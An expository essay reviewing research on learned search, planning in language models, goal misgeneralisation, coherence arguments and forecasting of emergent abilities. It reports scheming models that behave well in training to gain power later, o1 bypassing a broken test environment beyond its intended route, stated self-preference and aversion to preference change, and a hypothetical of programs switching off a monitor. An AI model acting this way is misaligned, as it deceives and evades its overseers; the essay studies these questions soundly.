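A network can also contain a working search whose result doesn't determine its final output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have ranked first after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output didn't. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the late layers favoured safe play, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of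 the puzzles. The tree search used in training would have put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the right move, so the training objective was not the cause of the errors.

In Leela, a general tendency towards caution sometimes overrides the learned optimiser's criterion. This is a problem for the 2019 argument, which assumes that the criterion determines what the optimiser does.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

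Language models write one token at a time, so a model could complete a couplet by looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced the company's research on questions such as whether models plan ahead.

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that usually correspond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they inserted a chosen word's features in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning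 or Improvisation?* that even in this model, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, proposed a strict test for planning. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and also shape the words that lead up to it. Being able to predict the later word with a probe isn't enough, because a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future without planning anything. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably chose "an", and it did so less often when they switched off its features for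 the planned word. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

Other attempts to repeat the result with public models have been mixed:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering a model towards a different rhyme also changes earlier words in the line, which is what planning predicts.
- In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), information about the rhyme was clearly concentrated at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested.
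- Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and replaced all their activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

Jacopin takes the negative result as limiting where the finding applies rather than refuting it. That seems fair, since the models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Planning generally becomes more common in larger models, but how far ahead they plan is less clear, and the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. A planned rhyme is also a very modest goal, since the poem requires it and the goal lasts only until the end of the line.

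### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had only imaginary examples like the red doors. Taufeeque and colleagues write that, because researchers had no real learned optimisers to study, they turned to the narrower question of whether what a network learns to pursue can differ from what its reward favoured.

In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it, the character still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

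This is called goal misgeneralisation. A network that couldn't cope with new levels would have fallen into pits, but this one kept its skill and used it to reach the end of the level, which had never been rewarded in its own right. The developers had specified the reward correctly, since it was always for the coin, but in the training levels reaching the coin always meant reaching the end.

The same team tried a game in which keys open chests and only the chests earn a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to collect them. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it had no use for, much like the language model in the grids. Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described further cases. One network had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert player. When the researchers replaced the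 expert with a player that chose the wrong order, the network followed that player too and lost points.

In CoinRun, putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common. Varied training therefore helps, but the researchers knew which two outcomes to separate because they had linked them. The developers of a general-purpose model have no list of everything that coincided with reward in its training. However, the experiment shows only what a network does when its training didn't distinguish between two goals. It doesn't show that networks drift towards dangerous goals or resist correction.

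### Stored responses or a fresh search

"Goal" may even be too strong a word for what the CoinRun network learned. The network might represent the end of the level and look for a way to get there, or it might just have a habit of moving right and jumping over things. On the rival account of what training produces, most networks are like the second description. Training stores good responses to many kinds of situation, and the network mostly retrieves and combines them when it runs. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought this was probably true of many networks, because developers used so much more computing power to train a network than to run it. Sandmann and colleagues cite a more recent finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a general method.

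Whether a network searches matters most when it has learned the wrong thing and someone tries to stop it, because a network that searches is more likely to find a way around the attempt. To tell whether a network searches, researchers have to create situations where it would behave differently if it did.

More time to think may improve a search, whereas a stored response is ready immediately. When Guez and colleagues showed the Sokoban network the first position ten times before it moved, its solve rate rose by 4.7 per cent. This suggests that the network searches but doesn't prove it, since rules of thumb applied repeatedly could also correct one another.

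One way to test whether a network plans is to give it unfamiliar problems. Bush and colleagues saw the network form plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. No set of stored routes would cover that level. For CoinRun, a test could use levels where the only way to the right-hand end begins by going left. A network that had only a habit of moving right would get stuck, while one that looks for a route would turn round.

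If a network really works through a plan, changing one step should change whatever depends on it. This happened in Sokoban when the researchers removed the negative values at the wall.

Changing the target is the most informative test for goals, because a network that searches can find a way to reach the new target, unlike the chess program that looks up its moves in a table. The Sokoban experiments mostly changed routes, not what counts as a solution. The rhyming experiments come closer to this test, because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a different line to reach the word that the researchers had inserted.

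The Sokoban network does too well on these tests for stored responses to be the whole explanation. Leela uses both stored responses and look-ahead, and a stored tendency toward cautious moves can override the look-ahead. In language models, the internal evidence so far shows planning of a word or a line of verse, but not a lasting goal.

Language models that write out their reasoning make it even harder to separate stored responses from search. Each step may be a stored response, but a model that tries one approach, detects a mistake and switches to another is searching, even if no single pass through the network performs a search. DeepSeek-R1 did this more often after its developers rewarded it for correct answers. People can read much of this search, but the text may not show what criterion the model uses to choose between approaches.

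## Whether greater intelligence brings more coherent goals

The planning researchers have found inside networks covers one puzzle, a few chess moves or a line of verse. Many people expect more capable systems to have goals that last longer and fit together better, whether or not their developers want this. Some base this expectation on decision theory, and others on the kind of work developers want AI systems to do.

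### The money pump

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with a hypothetical customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. She will pay one cent to exchange a slice for one she likes better, and she starts with a mushroom slice and a dollar.

| What she does | Slice she then has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Mushroom | $1.00 |
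| Pays a cent for pineapple | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Pays a cent for onion | Onion | $0.98 |
| Pays a cent for mushroom | Mushroom | $0.97 |

She has paid three cents to get back the slice she started with, and the seller can take 99 cents from her in 33 rounds. (In Yudkowsky's version she pays for only one of the three swaps, but she still loses money.) Decision theorists call this a money pump. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy, such as keeping her slice, is better in at least one way she cares about and worse in none. No set of scores for the toppings could match her preferences, because onion would have to score higher than itself.

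Inconsistent exchange rates cause the same trouble. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all the apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. If she had valued an orange at the same number of apples throughout, she would have refused at least one of the trades.

The consistent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, a coin toss that pays an orange for heads and three plums for tails is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. Someone with these values should trade an apple for the coin toss.

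The coherence argument generalises from such cases:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore they will act as if they maximised expected utility.

People who accept the argument often add that such systems will gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with most goals. The argument doesn't imply any particular preferences, because any of the six consistent rankings of three toppings would protect the pizza customer. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect consistency takes too much computation in complicated problems, though he suspects that people couldn't spot a much more intelligent machine's remaining inconsistencies.

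### What the theorems leave open

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected that the conclusion is nearly empty because any behaviour maximises some utility function (the triviality problem). If the pizza customer enjoys swapping, three cents may be a fair price for the fun. A robot whose motors follow random numbers also counts as a maximiser, but it won't gather resources or stop anyone from unplugging it. The worrying conclusion requires the further assumption that the system's utility depends mainly on how the world turns out, not on what the system does along the way.

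Defenders of the argument answer that training supplies the missing premise. Developers mostly reward results, so a system that wasted effort going in circles would score badly, and training would remove that behaviour. This is a good answer, but the conclusion then depends on a prediction about how developers will train their systems, which no theorem provides. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence considerations make goal-directed behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's logic but proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when a utility function predicts it well. This definition excludes the random robot but leaves open how many future systems will resemble it.

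The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that the first premise is false. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the agent to be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorem does not cover exploitation. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

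An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences. Thornley's example is a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single scale of utility can describe her preferences.

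A seller might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. If she has the egg and a dollar, she may trade both for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then trade the album for the egg alone, leaving her a dollar poorer. She can protect herself by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

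A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a stronger case against other possible arguments for completeness. Others think a coherence theorem need only show that avoiding one kind of self-defeating behaviour requires one kind of consistency. Several theorems do that, but together they don't establish the first premise. Capable systems probably won't pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, at least not in ways that people notice. They could still have preferential gaps, or care about things other than outcomes, without losing anything they value.

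### Whether long tasks produce lasting goals

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers want systems that can finish long, difficult tasks, which contain obstacles that nobody foresaw. A system that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will finish more tasks, so training will strengthen whatever makes it persist. They expect the resulting system to behave as though it wants things, and see no reason it should want only what its developers intended.

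One of their examples is o1, a model that OpenAI tested on hacking exercises in 2024. In one exercise, the server o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a set-up mistake. The model found a way into the system that managed the servers and started a new copy of that server with a command that printed the secret file. OpenAI had not planned for it to solve the exercise that way.

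This is a strong argument that training on long tasks will produce persistence within a task, but a weaker one that it will produce goals that last from one task to the next. A good builder, for example, works around every problem in a kitchen renovation and then goes home. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that some aims, such as getting more information or more access, help with nearly every task, so training might reinforce them thousands of times. But if developers reward stopping when the work is done, training would reinforce that too.

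*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, faults the book for offering no theory that data could refute. That may be true of its predictions about what superintelligent systems would prefer, but the argument about long tasks is testable. If it is right, systems trained on longer tasks should get around more obstacles, including restrictions their developers imposed on purpose.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that AI could match or exceed people at every kind of work as a collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a bridge and another look for flaws, while people choose which design to build. Each service could be extremely good at its job without having goals for what happens after the job ends. Drexler thought people could even automate AI research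 this way, without any single system needing a long-term goal.

Bounded services may be less convenient than one system that does everything, and they offer little protection if people approve plans they don't understand. Developers are also working hard on systems that can handle long projects alone. Drexler's proposal therefore describes what people could build more convincingly than it predicts what they will build. Still, longer tasks do not require open-ended goals, since even a project that lasts months can have a budget and an end date.

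### Counting possible goals

If training does produce lasting goals, their usefulness during training may not determine what they are, because many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour. In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls systems "schemers" if they behave well in training only so that they can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well in training, whereas a system that values good behaviour for itself needs fairly specific goals. On the strict version of this counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible systems that score well are schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves to be taken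 seriously.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody. They took a network that other researchers had trained on 992 sums of two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 different rules fit all the training examples. Almost all of these rules give wrong answers to nearly every other sum. By the strict argument, training should have produced one of them, but the network learned to get new sums right, as the clock network did.

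Networks can represent the bad rules, but ordinary training almost never produces them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that got their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training produces, yet ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that nobody should treat all the possibilities as equally likely.

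The parody shows that the strict argument fails, but it offers little reassurance about schemers. A network that has learned a bad rule for addition gives wrong answers on new sums, whereas a schemer would pass every test that it recognised as a test. Success on new examples shows that training strongly favours some solutions over others, but not which goal it favours when two goals lead to the same behaviour on everything the developers check. The CoinRun network, for example, played new levels skilfully but still ran past the coin.

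Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that people could count or swap for another. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It would not hack a server or blackmail anyone to prevent lawsuits, because the classifier has learned only what safe and risky medical plans usually look like. So a criterion inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system will do, although never operating would still be a failure.

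### Whether stated preferences form a ranking

These arguments concern systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can already test whether larger models have more consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They repeated the questions and presented each pair of outcomes in both orders.

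Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their preferences were less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular was below 1 per cent. Deciding each answer by coin toss would make that chance 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

The researchers then looked for a utility function that fits the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness in the model's choices. The predicted probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is

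P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and each variance is ½, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. This formula predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. Larger models also valued gambles more nearly at their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

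Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed, although the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

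The method lets a model answer only "A" or "B", with no option for having no preference. If the model always picks "A" when it has no preference, averaging over both orders of the options makes it look indifferent, so the test can't distinguish indifference from Thornley's preferential gaps. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answer changed.

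The exchange rates are also fragile. Mazeika and colleagues calculated them by fitting a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. If *b* differs by 0.46, the rate is 1.6 to 1 when *a* = 1, but 10 to 1 when *a* = 0.2. When a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, a small difference in its answers between countries can therefore appear to be an extreme bias.

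The hardest problem is that consistency may come from knowledge. A better model would also rank cities by population more consistently, without having any goals for them. Different models' rankings became more alike as the models got larger, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. They did find that a probe could predict utilities from a model's internal activity, but that doesn't show that the model acts on them. The experiment shows that larger models can state a fairly consistent ranking of outcomes, but it provides much less evidence that they would work to bring about the outcomes they rank highest.

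### Systematic and random errors

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that intelligence makes behaviour more coherent, since people are the most intelligent animals but have inconsistent, changing aims. He tested the idea by asking scientists he knew to list 60 organisms, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well a single fixed goal would explain each one's behaviour. Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities less coherent.

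This was a survey of opinions, and the raters often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive and noted that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. A less coherent system can also be more effective. For example, a system that applies half of its 100 units of ability to its goal uses 50 units, while one that applies 90 per cent of its 10 units uses only 9.

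Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used measurements instead of opinions. They gave models the same task many times and divided the average error into a systematic part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance. They call the random share of the total "error-incoherence". The table shows this calculation for a question whose correct answer is 100.

| The model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error | Random share |
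|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters.

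The random share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more than the median amount of reasoning had a clearly larger random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning had a much smaller effect, and it lowered the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

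As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their error fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks were more accurate, but their systematic error shrank faster than their random error. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

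Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging four answers left a quarter of it. A system acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't take an action back and try again. The researchers therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

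The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes that conclusion because the random share of error can rise even as total error falls sharply. If the squared bias falls from 100 to 1 and the variance from 100 to 9, the random share rises from 50 to 90 per cent while the total error falls from 200 to 10. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. The critic also notes that in Google's Gemma 3 models, the random share fell with size in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. The small networks in the imitation experiment made systematic errors because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

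One of the researchers replied, agreeing with some of these points. They said they had measured how consistent errors are across samples, and had not studied whether the errors within a single long run are consistent with each other. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which appears in the conference listing, used the term "incoherence", which the later version narrows to "error-incoherence".

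Hägele and colleagues also make an important exception to their forecast. In the tasks they used, they saw no meaningful gap between what developers wanted and what they rewarded. They worry that where such a gap exists, greater ability would remove the other errors and leave the systematic error the gap causes.

### Whether the two results conflict

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become more random on long tasks. These results are compatible because consistent preferences don't require consistent performance, just as a person can have settled political opinions and still play chess erratically. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for one-letter answers about their preferences and fitted utilities to repeated answers, which smooths out random variation much as averaging does. Hägele and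 colleagues compared repeated attempts at tasks that have a correct result. They also found that larger models' errors were less random on easy multiple-choice questions, the tasks most similar to those Mazeika and colleagues used.

Neither experiment tests whether a model pursues a lasting goal. A model that makes random errors could still have one, because how random its behavior looks depends on which feature of the outcome one measures. If a model attempts a programming task 30 times, it might write 30 very different programs that all switch off the same monitoring tool. Comparing the code line by line would show a great deal of variation, even though the effect on the monitor is the same every time.

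## Whether new abilities in language models can be predicted

Mazeika and colleagues could track how preferences became more consistent as models grew because even small models gave measurable answers. When small models lack an ability entirely, researchers have no such trend to follow. This is a problem for developers, who want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it, and for anyone who wants a warning before a model learns to do something dangerous.

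Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from the model's size, data or computing power. A common one is *L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and *N*₀ and α are fitted constants. Individual skills have been much harder to forecast. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

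One example is adding three-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of these sums right, and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues noted a score of 80 per cent for a model with 175 billion parameters. Someone who had seen only the two smaller models' results would hardly have expected the largest to score 80 per cent.

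Experts also misjudged what making models larger could do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without such a redesign. But size was not the only factor. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while the largest GPT-3 did not, and Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

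### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps may come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

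| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When the loss halves twice, from 0.22 to 0.05, the model goes from answering one question in nine correctly to three in five. A model that gets half of its tokens right produces a fully correct answer only about once in a thousand attempts. It will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions, so the ability seems to be missing.

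Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they counted only fully correct answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

The figures for three-digit addition fit this explanation fairly well. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right. The models were also unevenly spaced in size. The 13-billion-parameter model was about twice as large as the 6-billion one, but the 175-billion model was more than 13 times as large as the 13-billion one. For each doubling in size, accuracy per digit rose by about 19 percentage points in the first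 step and 13 in the second. By this rough calculation, progress did not speed up.

Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in another way. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent while the most probable wrong option stays at 35, its score on that question stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. Exact-match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image classifiers, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

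### What a smoother score leaves standing

People often need the whole answer to be right. Berti and his co-authors give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that writes 2724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. For someone who wants to rely on the model's sums, going from 8 to 80 per cent of answers fully correct is a big change, however smoothly accuracy on individual digits improved.

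The reply is more useful as advice on forecasting, which is to predict a quantity that changes smoothly and then convert it into the score people care about. The conversion is easy for ten-token answers, but for multiple-choice questions it also requires predicting how the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options will change. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already seen the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improve while accuracy was still close to chance, but they could not predict from this when accuracy would rise.

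Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and part of their evidence depends on a strict definition of a jump. They scored each case by dividing the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Berti and colleagues object that a case needed a score of 100 to count as a jump, while four models with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would score only 8.5. They add that a few tasks, such as modular arithmetic, showed sharp jumps even when researchers gave partial credit.

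For some tasks, a jump is unavoidable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, whichever score is used.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size and found jumps in performance. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to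 about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent.

Smoother scoring of the exam questions did not remove the threshold. The probability that models gave to the right option began to rise only at about the same loss. A second measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but only because models had become less confident in their guesses, which does not support Schaeffer. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 per cent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and no model beat that before the threshold.

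If the threshold is known, a scaling law for loss can predict which larger model will reach it. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models that crossed it, and their value of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Loss can also be a poor guide to abilities when the training data changes. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Basque, training one version only on Basque and another on Basque and some English. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the version trained with English improved suddenly on the tests. The other had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

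### Luck in training

Developers usually train a large model only once, so a jump in ability may partly reflect luck. The survey describes a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying the random seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see a sharp jump or a steady rise, depending on which runs succeeded.

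In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 versions of small Qwen models on text that included exam questions. They still found the two groups when they measured loss on the answers, which is a smooth score.

This is like the random patterns in the Game of Life, where one can learn the odds of a glider without being able to predict what a particular pattern will do. A developer with enough small runs may be able to forecast the chance that a large run will succeed. If the developer can afford only one large run, that chance may be all anyone can know in advance.

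### Giving small models part of the answer

Forecasting a test score is hardest when all the small models score close to zero. One can let a model try each question until it succeeds, but a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts per question. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead make the questions easier by giving models part of the solution. They tried three kinds of hint:

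- **Truncation.** The model sees the beginning of a worked solution and has to finish it.
- **Masking.** The model sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model that has read the solution influences the choice of each token. At each step, the researchers add its scores for the possible next tokens, multiplied by the hint level, to the scores of the model they are testing.

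Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help acted much like a larger model. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to both:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

Here *C* is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, *H* is the hint level, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. *F* is a floor for models that are guessing, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The researchers fitted the formula to small models at every hint level, then set *H* to zero to forecast how a large model will do without hints.

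The table shows why this works, using invented numbers and a curve that runs from 0 to 1. In this example, giving the model a quarter of the solution helps as much as using ten times the training compute.

| Training compute | No hint | A quarter of the solution | Half of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 10 units | 4.7% | 27% | 73% |
| 100 units | 27% | 73% | 95% |
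| 1,000 units | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Without hints, the two smallest models score so low that a short test can barely distinguish their scores from zero. When given half of the solution, they score 27 and 73 per cent. From the hinted scores in the first two rows, we can calculate both slopes of the curve and then the rest of the table, including the score of 73 per cent for a model with a thousand times the compute.

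The most thorough test used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe and up to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The largest model solved 25.9 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A hinted law that used logit mixing, fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute reduced the error only to 12 points.

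Ordinary laws did even worse with some other families. An ordinary law based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would solve nearly all the AIME competition problems, but the model solved 12 per cent. The forecast made with hints was off by 3 percentage points. Across all the families tested on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult questions from many fields), hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

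That is a large improvement, but the method has weaknesses. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low over long distances and truncation gave ones that were much too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. Luck in training also affected accuracy. Forecasts from logit mixing were off by 3.3 points on average with several training runs at most sizes, but by 10.2 with only the original runs. The main comparison also leaves out families in which every model scored zero without hints, so it doesn't test how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

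### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, where a model reads an expert's solution without writing anything itself. At each token, they record measures such as how uncertain the model's prediction was and whether the expert's choice was among its top five. They then weight the tokens in different ways, for example by counting rare words more heavily, to produce 80 "proxy metrics".

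The researchers compared 18 models on six difficult tests in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used four of the tests to learn how to combine the metrics, then used the combination to predict how the models would rank on the other two. The predicted rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36. The best single metric reached 0.54, so combining several metrics accounted for much of the improvement.

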